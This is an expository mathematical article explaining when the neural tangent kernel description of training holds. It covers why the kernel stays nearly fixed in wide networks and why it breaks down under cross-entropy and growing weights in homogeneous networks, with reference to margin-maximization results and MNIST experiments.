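# Why the neural tangent kernel account fails when weights grow during training

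## What the neural tangent kernel describes and when it applies

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) describes how a neural network's outputs change as gradient descent adjusts its weights. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are. Kernel methods, an older family of learning algorithms with a well-developed theory, use such a function to compare a new input with the training inputs and predict its output. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced the NTK in *Neural Tangent Kernel* and proved that a fully connected network under gradient descent becomes a kernel method in the limit where its hidden layers grow infinitely wide.

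Training a neural network usually means minimizing a non-convex loss, for which there are few general guarantees. In the infinite-width limit, training on squared error reduces to a linear differential equation with a closed-form solution. We can then compute how fast the network learns, which patterns it learns first, and what it predicts at the end of training.

The neural tangent kernel account applies only while the weights stay near their random starting values, though "near" needs a careful definition. Two common ways of training push the weights steadily away from those values. One is minimizing cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, on data the network can fit perfectly. The other is training a network with normalization layers, which make its output insensitive to the size of its weights.

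### The tangent kernel

Write $f(x;\theta)$ for the output of a network on input $x$, where $\theta$ is the vector of all its weights and the output, for simplicity, is a single number. The training set has $N$ pairs $(x_j, y_j)$, and a loss function $\ell$ puts a penalty on each prediction. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps, the weights move according to

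$$\frac{d\theta_t}{dt} = \sum_{j=1}^{N} s_j(t)\,\nabla_\theta f(x_j;\theta_t), \qquad s_j(t) = -\ell'\big(f(x_j;\theta_t),\,y_j\big).$$

The number $s_j(t)$ is the training signal from example $j$. For the squared loss $\frac12(f-y)^2$ it is the remaining error, $y_j - f(x_j;\theta_t)$.

The outputs move because the weights do. By the chain rule, $f_t(x) = f(x;\theta_t)$ changes at a rate equal to the inner product of its own gradient with $d\theta_t/dt$. The survey by Golikov, Pokonechnyy and Korviakov (2022), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, sets this out in two lines:

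$$\frac{df_t(x)}{dt} = \sum_{j=1}^{N} K_t(x,x_j)\,s_j(t), \qquad K_t(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_t)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta_t).$$

$K_t$ is the tangent kernel, also known as the empirical NTK. If two inputs have similar gradients, an update that corrects the output on one also shifts the output on the other, and $K_t$ gives the size of that shift. The equation is exact for differentiable networks of any width. But $K_t$ depends on $\theta_t$, which the equation does not determine, so in general the equation cannot be solved.

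### What a fixed kernel gives

Suppose that the kernel stayed at its starting value $K_0$. A natural model with this property is the linearization of the network at its starting weights,

$$f^{\text{lin}}(x;\theta) = f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

This is the first-order Taylor expansion in the weights. It can still be highly nonlinear in the input $x$, but its gradient with respect to $\theta$ does not depend on $\theta$, so its kernel stays constant. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020) point out in *On the linearity of large non-linear models* that the converse also holds, so a model has a constant tangent kernel if and only if it is linear in its weights.

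For squared loss the assumption solves everything. Collect the errors on the training set in a vector $r(t)$ with entries $f_t(x_j) - y_j$, and let $K_0$ also stand for the $N\times N$ matrix of kernel values between training inputs. Then

$$\frac{dr}{dt} = -K_0\,r, \qquad r(t) = e^{-K_0 t}\,r(0).$$

Along each eigenvector of $K_0$, the error shrinks like $e^{-\lambda_i t}$, where $\lambda_i$ is the eigenvalue, so the network learns the patterns with large eigenvalues first. Jacot and colleagues computed the leading eigenvalues for 512 handwritten digits, using a network with 10,000 neurons per layer. The largest, 0.0457, belonged to a pattern that was almost constant across the images. The second was 0.00108, so the error along its eigenvector shrinks about forty times more slowly.

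Predictions on a new input follow from the same solution:

$$f_t(x) = f_0(x) - K_0(x,X)\,K_0^{-1}\big(I - e^{-K_0 t}\big)\,r(0),$$

where $K_0(x,X)$ is the row of kernel values between $x$ and the training inputs. As $t$ goes to infinity this becomes ordinary kernel regression, plus a term that depends on the random function the network computed before training.

### Why width keeps the kernel still

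Real networks are not linear in their weights. Very wide ones nearly are, and a network with one hidden layer shows why. Liu and colleagues take

$$f(x;w) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} v_i\,\sigma(w_i x),$$

where $x$ is a number, $m$ is the width, the output weights $v_i$ are fixed at $+1$ or $-1$, and the hidden weights $w_i$ start as independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The activation $\sigma$ is smooth, for instance tanh.

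The Jacobian, here simply the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, has entries $v_i\,\sigma'(w_i x)\,x/\sqrt m$. Its squared length is

$$\|\nabla_w f\|^2 = \frac{x^2}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sigma'(w_i x)^2,$$

an average over neurons, which settles at a constant as $m$ grows. The Jacobian is of order 1. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, is diagonal, since each weight feeds only its own neuron. Its diagonal entries are $v_i\,\sigma''(w_i x)\,x^2/\sqrt m$. The spectral norm of a diagonal matrix, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, is its largest entry in absolute value, so if $|\sigma''|\le\beta$ and $|x|\le C$, then

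$$\|H\| \le \frac{\beta C^2}{\sqrt m}.$$

The squared gradient and the norm of the Hessian differ in size because the first is a sum over $m$ small terms and the second is a maximum over them.

If the weight vector moves a Euclidean distance of at most $R$, the gradient changes by at most $R$ times the largest Hessian norm along the way. The kernel is an inner product of two gradients, so if gradients have length at most $G$, it changes by at most $2G\,\beta C^2R/\sqrt m$. For tanh and inputs no larger than 1, this bound is $2R/\sqrt m$. With $m = 10{,}000$ and $R = 1$, the kernel can change by at most 0.02. With the same width and $R = 50$, the bound reaches 1, the largest value this kernel can take, and no longer gives any information. If the weights move twice as far, keeping the same bound requires four times the width.

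For deep networks with a linear output layer, the calculation is longer but the result is almost the same. Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026) restate it as a lemma in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*: in a ball of any fixed radius around the starting weights, once the width $n$ is large enough, the Jacobian is at most a constant and the Hessian is at most a constant times $(\log n)^c/\sqrt n$. The constants do not depend on the radius, but the required width does.

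Whether the kernel stays nearly fixed also depends on the network's structure. Liu and colleagues show that a nonlinear function on the output, or a narrow layer in the middle, generally keeps the Hessian from becoming small relative to the gradient, so the kernel changes during training however wide the other layers are. Softmax, which turns a classifier's raw outputs (its logits) into probabilities, is one such function, so the kernel account applies to the logits, with softmax counted as part of the loss.

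The kernel account also depends on the factor $1/\sqrt m$. Golikov and colleagues compare the network above, with its output weights now trained too, to the version common in practice, which drops the factor and starts the output weights at size $1/\sqrt m$. Both compute the same random functions at the start, but in the practical version the tangent kernel grows in proportion to the width. If the step size is not adjusted for width, each output weight receives an update of order 1, far larger than its starting value, and there is no reason to expect the kernel to settle.

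### Which distance has to stay small

Liu and colleagues object to the common informal claim that the weights of a wide network barely move, because whether this is true depends on how the movement is measured. Each weight moves by about $1/\sqrt m$, which vanishes as the width $m$ grows, but there are $m$ weights, so the Euclidean length of the whole change is of order 1. This length cannot vanish with width, because moving the output at $x$ from its starting value $f_0(x)$ to its target $y$ requires a change of at least $|f_0(x)-y|$ divided by the largest gradient length, and both quantities stay of order 1. The kernel stays nearly constant because the network is nearly linear in its weights over a ball of fixed radius around their starting values, and training ends inside that ball.

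The choice of measure enters the standard bound on the linearization error, which is the remainder term in Taylor's theorem:

$$\big|f(x;\theta) - f^{\text{lin}}(x;\theta)\big| \;\le\; \tfrac12\,\sup\|H\|\;\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2.$$

Both factors on the right depend on how one measures length in the space of weights, and written proofs usually leave this implicit. A proof assistant does not allow that. Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, wrote out the argument for two-layer networks in Lean, a program that accepts a theorem only when every step checks, and had to fix a norm. The obvious candidate was the sup norm, the largest change in any one neuron. It gives a bad answer. A unit change in the sup norm lets every neuron move by 1 at once. When both layers are trainable, the second derivative contains the cross term

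$$\frac{2}{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\delta a_j\,\sigma'(w_j\cdot x+b_j)\,(\delta w_j\cdot x),$$

where $\delta a_j$ and $\delta w_j$ are the changes in neuron $j$'s output and input weights and $b_j$ is its bias, a constant added to its input. With all $m$ terms aligned, the sum is of order $m$ and the Hessian norm of order $\sqrt m$. Combined with a distance of order 1, the Taylor bound then grows with width. In the Euclidean norm a unit change has to spread itself over the neurons, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality caps the sum at a constant, and the Hessian norm is of order $1/\sqrt m$. With a distance of order 1, the linearization error is of order $1/\sqrt m$, as it should be.

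Zhu presents this as an obstruction to the sup-norm route, but it is one only if the sup-norm distance is of order 1. Zhu's own theorem shows that each neuron moves by order $1/\sqrt m$, so the error is of order $\sqrt m\cdot(1/\sqrt m)^2 = 1/\sqrt m$, the same as in the Euclidean norm. Either norm works if the Hessian and the distance are both measured in it. Multiplying the small Euclidean Hessian by the square of the small per-weight movement mixes the norms and gives an error of order $m^{-3/2}$, which is far too small. When weights grow, the relevant quantity is the Euclidean distance from the starting point relative to the square root of the width.

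### The condition in the original theorem

Jacot and colleagues did not argue through the Hessian. Their first theorem concerns the start of training. As the hidden layers grow wide one after another, the tangent kernel at initialization, which is random because the weights are, approaches a fixed function, the limiting NTK. In the two-layer example this is the law of large numbers, since the kernel is an average over independent neurons. For deeper networks the limit follows layer by layer:

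$$K^{(L+1)}_\infty(x,x') = K^{(L)}_\infty(x,x')\,\dot\Sigma^{(L+1)}(x,x') + \Sigma^{(L+1)}(x,x').$$

Here $\Sigma^{(L+1)}$ is the covariance of the outputs at $x$ and $x'$ across random initializations, and $\dot\Sigma^{(L+1)}$ is the average product of the activation's slopes for the two inputs. The first term comes from all the layers below the output layer, and the last from the output layer itself. The limit depends only on the depth, the activation and the variance of the initial weights.

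The second theorem concerns training. Let $\|s(t)\|$ be the root-mean-square training signal over the examples. Fix a time $T$, and suppose that

$$\int_0^T \|s(t)\|\,dt$$

stays stochastically bounded as the widths go to infinity, meaning that for any chosen probability short of one, some bound independent of width holds with that probability. Suppose also that the activation has bounded first and second derivatives. Then the tangent kernel converges to the limiting NTK uniformly for all times up to $T$.

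The integral appears because it controls how far the weights travel. Their speed is at most the size of the Jacobian times the size of the signal, so the accumulated signal bounds the length of their path. In the proof, Jacot and colleagues follow a quantity $A(t)$ that bounds the activation of a neuron together with the length of its outgoing weight vector. They show that it grows at a rate of at most $(c/\sqrt n)\,\|s(t)\|\,A(t)$ for a constant $c$, and hence that

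$$A(t) \le A(0)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{c}{\sqrt n}\int_0^t\|s(u)\|\,du\Big).$$

If the integral stays bounded, the exponent goes to zero as the width $n$ grows, and the hidden layers barely change. The proof does not guarantee this if the integral grows as fast as $\sqrt n$.

Least-squares regression meets the condition. Its signal is the error $r$, which never grows because $d\|r\|^2/dt = -2\,r^\top K_t\,r$ and $K_t$ is positive semidefinite. The integral up to time $T$ is therefore at most $T\|r(0)\|$. A stronger bound holds when the limiting NTK matrix has a positive smallest eigenvalue $\lambda$. Jacot and colleagues prove that it does when the inputs lie on a sphere, the activation is not a polynomial and the network has at least one hidden layer. As long as the smallest eigenvalue of $K_t$ stays above $\lambda/2$, the error decays exponentially, $\|r(t)\| \le e^{-\lambda t/2}\|r(0)\|$. Its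 integral over all time is then at most $2\|r(0)\|/\lambda$, so the weights travel a finite distance however long the network trains.

This reasoning is circular. The kernel stays nearly constant because the weights move little, the weights move little because the error decays, and the error decays because the kernel stays nearly constant. The standard proof avoids the circularity by considering the first time the kernel's smallest eigenvalue could fall to $\lambda/2$. Until then, the error decays exponentially, so the weights stay within a fixed distance of their initial values. In a wide enough network, that distance is too small to lower the eigenvalue by $\lambda/2$, so it never falls that far.

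Zhu's machine-checked theorem covers this whole loop for a two-layer tanh network with squared loss and frozen biases. The neurons start in duplicate pairs with opposite output weights, so the initial output is exactly zero. If $\lambda$ is positive and the network is wide enough, with high probability gradient flow exists, is unique, and drives the squared error down at least as fast as $e^{-\lambda t/2}$. The required width grows like $N^4/\lambda^4$ when the targets are of ordinary size. For 16 training examples in 8 dimensions, where Zhu estimates $\lambda$ at between 0.048 and 0.066, the required width is between 2.5 and 5.4 quadrillion neurons.

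Those widths are sufficient, but small experiments suggest that they are far from necessary. Jacot and colleagues trained four-layer networks for 200 steps on a toy regression problem. The kernel grew visibly at width 500 and stayed almost fixed at width 10,000. The narrower networks also appeared to learn faster. Jacot and colleagues attribute this to the kernel's growth, since multiplying the kernel by a factor has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by that factor.

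The smoothness assumptions also seem unnecessary. ReLU, the most common activation, outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through, so it has a kink at zero and no second derivative there. Chaudhari and Moura (2026), in *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks*, study a one-hidden-layer ReLU network in which only the biases train. The tangent kernel between two inputs is a constant times the fraction of neurons active on both, so it changes only when a neuron switches on or off. Up to a time $T$, each bias moves by at most a multiple of $T/\sqrt m$. Only neurons that started within that distance of their threshold can switch, and with high probability at most about $\sqrt m$ of the $m$ neurons do. The kernel therefore changes by order $1/\sqrt m$, with a constant that grows with $T$ in this argument.

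### Lazy training as a matter of scale

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2019), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, argued that this behavior is not specific to neural networks or to width. Early in training, any smooth model follows nearly the same path as its linearization. They called training lazy when the two paths stay close until training stops.

Their criterion comes from comparing two rates. Let $h(w)$ be the vector of the model's outputs, $F(w)$ the loss, $Dh$ the Jacobian and $D^2h$ the second derivative. One small gradient step of size $\eta$ reduces the loss by a relative amount of about $\eta\|\nabla F\|^2/F$, and changes the Jacobian by a relative amount of at most $\eta\|\nabla F\|\,\|D^2h\|/\|Dh\|$. Training is lazy when the first is much larger than the second, so that the loss is gone before the Jacobian has noticeably changed. For squared loss with target $y^*$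 this becomes

$$\kappa = \|h(w_0)-y^*\|\;\frac{\|D^2h(w_0)\|}{\|Dh(w_0)\|^2} \ll 1,$$

a quantity they call the inverse relative scale of the model. A small $\kappa$ is sufficient for laziness, though not necessary.

If the output starts at zero, multiplying the model by a large factor $\alpha$ makes $\kappa$ small, because the starting error stays the same while the ratio of derivatives falls like $1/\alpha$. For a two-layer network of width $m$ whose output carries a factor $a(m)$, Chizat and colleagues find that $\kappa$ is at most of order $1/\sqrt m + 1/(m\,a(m))$. This bound goes to zero as $m$ grows under the NTK choice $a(m)=1/\sqrt m$, but stays at order 1 under $a(m)=1/m$. In this second regime, called the mean-field limit, the features keep changing during training at any width.

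Liu and colleagues dispute that rescaling explains why the kernel of a wide network stays constant. In the setting of Jacot and colleagues, the starting error is of order 1 without any rescaling, and $\kappa$ is small because the Hessian is small. Liu and colleagues are right about that setting, and they correctly note that the two-layer calculation by Chizat and colleagues does not rely on rescaling either. The two groups agree on the inequality but disagree about which factor in it explains the constant kernel.

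One version of the theorems covers a fixed training time, and another covers all time. Both concern gradient flow on the rescaled loss $R(\alpha h(w))/\alpha^2$, where $R$ is the loss as a function of the outputs. The gradient of $R$ is Lipschitz, meaning its rate of change is bounded.

Theorem 2.2 assumes $h(w_0)=0$ and shows that, up to a fixed time $T$, the weights stay within order $1/\alpha$ of their initial values and within order $1/\alpha^2$ of the linearized model's weights, while the outputs of the two models differ by order $1/\alpha$. The loss need not be convex, but the constants grow exponentially with $T$. For squared loss, Theorem 2.3 gives a better bound, in which the gap grows at most quadratically with the number of gradient steps.

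Theorem 2.4 holds for all time and asks for more. The loss $R$ must be strongly convex, meaning that its curvature is at least some $\mu>0$ in every direction at every point, and it must have a largest curvature $M$. The smallest singular value $\sigma_{\min}$ of the Jacobian must be positive, which amounts to a positive definite tangent kernel on the training set. The starting output must be small, and $\alpha$ must exceed a threshold that these constants determine. Then

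$$\|\alpha h(w(t))-y^*\| \le \sqrt{M/\mu}\;\|\alpha h(w_0)-y^*\|\;e^{-\mu\,\sigma_{\min}^2\,t/4},$$

and if the output starts at exactly zero, weights and outputs stay within order $1/\alpha$ of their linearized counterparts forever. The proof has the shape of the least-squares argument. Strong convexity supplies a finite target $y^*$ and makes the distance to it decay exponentially. The speed of the weights is proportional to that distance, so the total path is finite, and for large $\alpha$ it ends inside the ball where the kernel is still well behaved.

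Whether networks used in practice train lazily is a separate question, and the image classifiers that Chizat and colleagues tested lost accuracy as they became lazy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) similarly argues that a lazy-regime theorem may explain why a very wide network converges without explaining feature learning.

### Cross-entropy falls outside the all-time guarantee

Cross-entropy is convex but not strongly convex. With two classes labelled $+1$ and $-1$ and a single logit $f$, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-yf})$. Its second derivative is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of one class. This is about 0.000045 at a logit of 10 and approaches zero as the logit grows, so no positive $\mu$ bounds it from below everywhere. There is also no finite target $y^*$, since the loss keeps decreasing as $yf$ grows. With several classes there is another flat direction,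 because adding the same number to every logit leaves the loss unchanged. This one is harmless, and Plenk and colleagues remove it by subtracting the mean logit.

Strong convexity is more than the proof needs, so one might hope that a weaker condition would let cross-entropy in. Plenk and colleagues prove an all-time result for training without regularization that asks, besides a positive definite Hessian of the loss, for two-sided control of its gradient. On the set of outputs $z$ whose loss $\mathcal C(z)$ does not exceed a fixed bound on the starting loss, there must be positive constants $\mu$ and $K_2$ with

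$$2\mu\,\big(\mathcal C(z)-\inf\mathcal C\big) \;\le\; \|\nabla\mathcal C(z)\|^2 \;\le\; 2K_2\,\big(\mathcal C(z)-\inf\mathcal C\big).$$

Ordinary class labels violate the left-hand inequality. Once an example has a large correct logit $z$, its loss and gradient are both about $e^{-z}$. The squared gradient is then about $e^{-2z}$, which falls below any fixed fraction of the loss as $z$ grows. The gradient shrinks too quickly for the weights to reach zero loss within a finite distance.

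Over a fixed training time, by contrast, cross-entropy causes no difficulty. Each example's signal is at most 1 in size, so its integral up to time $T$ is at most $T$, and both the theorem of Jacot and colleagues and Theorem 2.2 of Chizat and colleagues apply. If the training time is fixed first and the network is then made wide enough, the kernel stays nearly constant. The account fails if the width is fixed first and training continues indefinitely. *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (2025) proves that, at any width, if the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel on the training set stays above a positive constant, the outputs at the training points tend to infinity. The weights must then eventually leave any ball of fixed radius around their starting values.

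## Homogeneous networks trained with logistic loss after every example is fitted

Weights can move arbitrarily far from their starting values without changing the tangent kernel. The simplest example is logistic regression, where the model is $f(x;w)=w\cdot x$. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes this as, in effect, a neural network with one neuron and no activation function. The model's gradient with respect to $w$ is $x$, so its tangent kernel is $x\cdot x'$ whatever the weights are.

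Suppose the data are linearly separable, so that some vector $w_*$ has $y_n\,w_*\cdot x_n>0$ for every training example. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent on the logistic loss then sends $\|w\|$ to infinity. The gradient is nonzero at every finite $w$, because each example's contribution to the update has a positive component along $w_*$. But gradient descent with a small enough step drives the gradient of a smooth loss to zero, which can happen here only if every $y_n\,w\cdot x_n$ grows without limit.

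They also found the rate and the direction:

$$w(t) = \hat w\,\log t + \text{remainder}, \qquad \hat w = \arg\min_w \|w\|^2 \ \text{ subject to } \ y_n\,w\cdot x_n\ge 1 \ \text{ for all } n.$$

The vector $\hat w$ is the hard-margin support vector machine (SVM), the linear classifier with the widest gap between its boundary and the nearest training examples. The remainder stays bounded for almost every dataset and never grows faster than $\log\log t$. The weights grow logarithmically because the loss has an exponential tail. If $w=g(t)\,\hat w$, the examples nearest the boundary have $y_n\,w\cdot x_n=g$ and contribute gradients of size about $e^{-g}$. So $g$ grows at a rate proportional to $e^{-g}$, which gives $\log t$ plus a constant. The share of the gradient from examples farther from the boundary shrinks exponentially as $g$ grows.

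The loss falls like $1/t$, but the direction of $w$ approaches that of $\hat w$ only like $1/\log t$. Halving the remaining error in the direction requires squaring the number of training steps.

The kernel account holds for logistic regression even as the weights grow, because a linear model is its own linearization and the linearized analysis is therefore exact at every moment. The all-time theorem of Chizat and colleagues, however, does not cover the logistic loss. Growing weights break the account only if the model is also nonlinear in its weights. For a nonlinear network on separable data, a lazy-training analysis would replace the network by its linearization at the starting weights. The theorem of Soudry and colleagues, applied to that linear model, then predicts that the classifier at the end of training is the hard-margin SVM in the tangent kernel at initialization.

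### How the kernel scales with the weights

A network is homogeneous of order $L$ if multiplying all its weights by any $c>0$ multiplies its output by $c^L$. ReLU networks without bias terms have this property, with $L$ equal to the number of layers, because each layer passes on the factors of $c$ from earlier layers and multiplies by one more.

Differentiate $f(x;c\theta)=c^L f(x;\theta)$ with respect to $\theta$. The left side gives $c\,\nabla_\theta f(x;c\theta)$ and the right side $c^L\,\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta)$, so the gradient scales as the weight norm to the power $L-1$. The tangent kernel is a product of two gradients. Writing $\rho=\|\theta\|$ for the weight norm and $u=\theta/\rho$ for the direction of the weights,

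$$K_\theta(x,x') = \rho^{\,2L-2}\,K_u(x,x').$$

The exponent is zero for logistic regression, where $L=1$. Doubling every weight of a four-layer network multiplies its outputs by 16 and its tangent kernel by 64.

### One example, worked by hand

Take a single training example with margin $q=y f(x;\theta)$ and exponential loss $\ell=e^{-q}$, which the logistic loss approaches for large $q$. Under gradient flow the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared length of its gradient, which is $\ell^2 K_t(x,x)$. Dividing by $-\ell^2$ gives

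$$\frac{d}{dt}\Big(\frac1\ell\Big) = K_t(x,x).$$

The reciprocal of the loss grows at a rate equal to the tangent kernel. If the kernel is frozen at $K_0$, the reciprocal grows linearly and the loss falls like $1/(K_0t)$.

To find what the kernel does in a homogeneous network we need Euler's identity. Differentiating $f(x;c\theta)=c^Lf(x;\theta)$ with respect to $c$ and setting $c=1$ gives

$$\theta\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta) = L\,f(x;\theta).$$

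Suppose the weight vector already points in the direction that gives the largest margin for its length. Then $\nabla q$ is parallel to $\theta$, and Euler's identity fixes its length at $Lq/\rho$. Homogeneity gives $q=\gamma\rho^L$, where $\gamma$ is the normalized margin, so $\rho=(q/\gamma)^{1/L}$ and

$$K_t(x,x) = \frac{L^2q^2}{\rho^2} = L^2\gamma^{2/L}\,q^{\,2-2/L}.$$

Since $q=\log(1/\ell)$, the reciprocal of the loss obeys an equation that contains nothing else, and its solution for large $t$ is

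$$\ell(t) \approx \frac{1}{L^2\gamma^{2/L}\;t\,(\log t)^{2-2/L}}.$$

A frozen kernel would give the factor $1/t$ alone. The extra power of the logarithm is the kernel's own growth.

As the loss falls from $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-6}$, the margin $q$ triples from 4.6 to 13.8. The table lists the changes in the other quantities over the same range of loss. Its last column compares the training time with that of a kernel frozen at its value when the loss was $10^{-2}$.

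| Order $L$ | Weight norm grows by | Tangent kernel grows by | A frozen kernel would take |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | the same time |
| 2 | 1.7 | 3 | 2.8 times as long |
| 4 | 1.3 | 5.2 | 4.6 times as long |

The weight norm is a poor guide to how much the kernel has changed. Of the three networks, the deepest is the one whose weights grow least, yet its kernel grows most.

These numbers hold if the starting norm is small, since the weights then line up with their final direction before the example is well fitted. A network that starts with large weights can fit the example while its weights barely change, and their growth can be hard to detect for a long time.

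### Many examples

With many examples, the weight vector keeps changing direction as it grows, and the calculation above no longer gives a closed equation. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, showed that the same rates still hold. Write $q_n=y_nf(x_n;\theta)$ for the margin of example $n$ and $E$ for the training loss summed over examples. Their theorems apply from the first time $t_0$ when $E$ is below a threshold, which is 1 for the exponential loss and $\log 2$ for the logistic loss. Below the threshold every $q_n$ is positive, so every example is classified correctly. But classifying every example correctly does not guarantee that $E$ is below the threshold, because $E$ is a sum. With 60,000 training examples, the average logistic loss has to be below about 0.00001, which happens well after the training error reaches zero.

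The central quantity is a smoothed version of the normalized margin. For the exponential loss it is

$$\tilde\gamma = \frac{\log(1/E)}{\rho^L},$$

which lies below the true normalized margin by at most $(\log N)/\rho^L$. Lyu and Li prove that under gradient flow $\tilde\gamma$ never decreases after $t_0$. Their proof splits the velocity of the weights into a part along $\theta$, which changes the norm, and a part at right angles to it, which changes the direction. The loss falls at a rate equal to the squared speed, so both parts lower it. Growth along $\theta$ by itself raises $\log(1/E)$ at least fast enough to keep up with $\rho^L$, and whatever the turning adds is surplus. The resulting inequality is

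$$\frac{d\log\tilde\gamma}{dt} \;\ge\; L\,\Big(\frac{d\log\rho}{dt}\Big)^{-1}\Big\|\frac{du}{dt}\Big\|^2,$$

so the smoothed margin strictly rises whenever the direction changes.

From this they derive the growth rates. The loss goes to zero and the weight norm to infinity, with

$$E(t) = \Theta\!\left(\frac{1}{t\,(\log t)^{2-2/L}}\right), \qquad \rho(t) = \Theta\!\left((\log t)^{1/L}\right),$$

where $\Theta$ means that the two sides stay within constant factors of each other. The same rates hold for gradient descent with a small constant step if the network is smooth, which excludes ReLU, and for gradient flow they hold for ReLU too.

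The tangent kernel then has to diverge. Euler's identity and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality give $\|\nabla f(x_n;\theta)\|\ge Lq_n/\rho$, and therefore

$$K_t(x_n,x_n) \;\ge\; \frac{L^2q_n^2}{\rho^2} \;\ge\; L^2\,\tilde\gamma(t_0)^2\,\rho^{\,2L-2}.$$

For any order above 1, the right side grows without limit, and the argument does not depend on the width. Under these conditions, increasing the width can delay the divergence but cannot prevent it.

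The direction of the weights also has a limit with a clear meaning. Consider the problem of finding the shortest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1,

$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad q_n(\theta)\ge1 \ \text{ for all } n,$$

which is the same as finding the direction with the largest normalized margin. Lyu and Li prove that every limit point of $u(t)$ points along a vector $\theta_*$ that meets the first-order optimality conditions of this problem:

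$$\theta_* = \sum_{n}\lambda_n\,y_n\,\nabla_\theta f(x_n;\theta_*), \qquad \lambda_n\ge0, \qquad \lambda_n=0 \ \text{ unless } \ q_n(\theta_*)=1.$$

These conditions guarantee the largest margin for a linear model. Maximizing a network's margin is not a convex problem, so gradient descent can converge to a direction that meets the conditions but has a smaller margin than another direction.

The theorem does not establish that the direction converges. Lyu and Li construct a smooth homogeneous function on which the direction circles forever. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, ruled this out for networks built from ReLU, max-pooling, linear and convolutional layers, trained by gradient flow on cross-entropy and similar losses. They assume that the network classifies the training set perfectly, but nothing about its width or initialization. The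 NTK theorems complement this result because they show how a wide network can reach perfect classification.

### The MNIST runs

Lyu and Li tested the theory on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a four-layer convolutional network. The network has bias terms only in its first layer, which keeps it homogeneous in its weights. Trained by stochastic gradient descent at a constant step size of 0.01, it fitted the training set after about 100 epochs (passes through the data). The normalized margin then kept rising slowly, reaching about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs.

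To reduce the loss $E$ further, the researchers raised the step size roughly in proportion to $1/E$ as the loss fell. This does not make training unstable, because the curvature of the loss shrinks in proportion to $E$, up to powers of $\log(1/E)$. The kernel's growth affects the curvature only through those logarithmic factors. The loss became so small that they had to rewrite the computation to avoid numerical underflow.

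| Epochs | Training loss | Normalized margin | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 38 | $10^{-10}$ | 0.0000565 | 99.3% |
| 75 | $10^{-15}$ | 0.0000950 | 99.3% |
| 107 | $10^{-20}$ | 0.000130 | 99.3% |
| 935 | $10^{-120}$ | 0.000461 | 99.2% |
| 10,000 | $10^{-882}$ | 0.00118 | 99.1% |

The normalized margin here is the smallest margin divided by the product of the four layers' weight norms. It rose by a factor of 21 between the first and last rows, and it can rise only if the direction of the weights changes. The loss determines the smallest margin up to an additive term of about $\log N$, which implies that the product of the norms grew by less, roughly four- to eightfold. So most of the increase in the raw margin came from changes in the direction of the weights, long after the network had fitted every example.

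Test accuracy fell slightly while the margin rose, which doesn't fit well with the idea that a larger margin explains better generalization. But the network from the last row was more robust than the one from the first, withstanding larger perturbations of its input images on both the training and the test set.

### Scale and shape

The formula $K_t=\rho^{2L-2}K_u$ separates changes in the kernel's scale from changes in its shape, meaning how strongly it couples each pair of inputs relative to the others. The factor $\rho^{2L-2}$ sets the scale, and $K_u$, which depends only on the direction of the weights, determines the shape.

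The lazy prediction for the final classifier fails because the kernel changes shape as well as scale. If only the scale changed, the prediction would still be right, even if the scale kept growing. Rescaling the kernel acts like changing the learning rate, so the outputs would follow the same path as under a fixed kernel of the same shape, only faster.

The order in which the two changes happen matters. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, studied homogeneous networks that start from very small weights and train on squared loss. If the weights start at scale $\sigma$, the output starts at order $\sigma^L$ and the kernel at order $\sigma^{2L-2}$. Both are tiny, so training begins slowly. In a two-layer linear network $f(x)=a^\top Wx$ the kernel is

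$$K_t(x,x') = x^\top W^\top W x' + \|a\|^2\,x\cdot x'.$$

The second term's shape is fixed, but the first term's can adapt to the task. During the slow start, the rows of $W$ line up with the direction of the target function, and the kernel's shape settles while the loss has barely fallen. The kernel's scale and the output later grow together and bring the loss down. When a two-layer ReLU network was trained on 1,000 MNIST images of zeros and ones, the shape settled at around time 50, while the scale and the loss began to change at around time 300. Regression with the final tangent kernel reproduced the trained network's predictions well, but regression with the initial kernel did not.

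This separation depends on whitened data, meaning inputs transformed to vary equally in all directions. On ordinary data, the kernel's shape still changes while the loss is falling, and the trained network matches the final kernel less closely. In general, the trained network's prediction includes a contribution from the tangent kernel at every moment of training, and it is not always a combination of final-kernel values. *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks* (2022) explains this for squared loss.

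### A kernel machine in the final kernel

For homogeneous networks under logistic loss the final kernel is enough, however the kernel got there. Take the optimality condition for $\theta_*$ and form the inner product of both sides with $\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_*)$ at a new input $x$. By Euler's identity the left side is $L\,f(x;\theta_*)$. The right side is a sum of tangent kernel values. Hence

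$$f(x;\theta_*) = \frac1L\sum_n\lambda_n\,y_n\,K_{\theta_*}(x,x_n).$$

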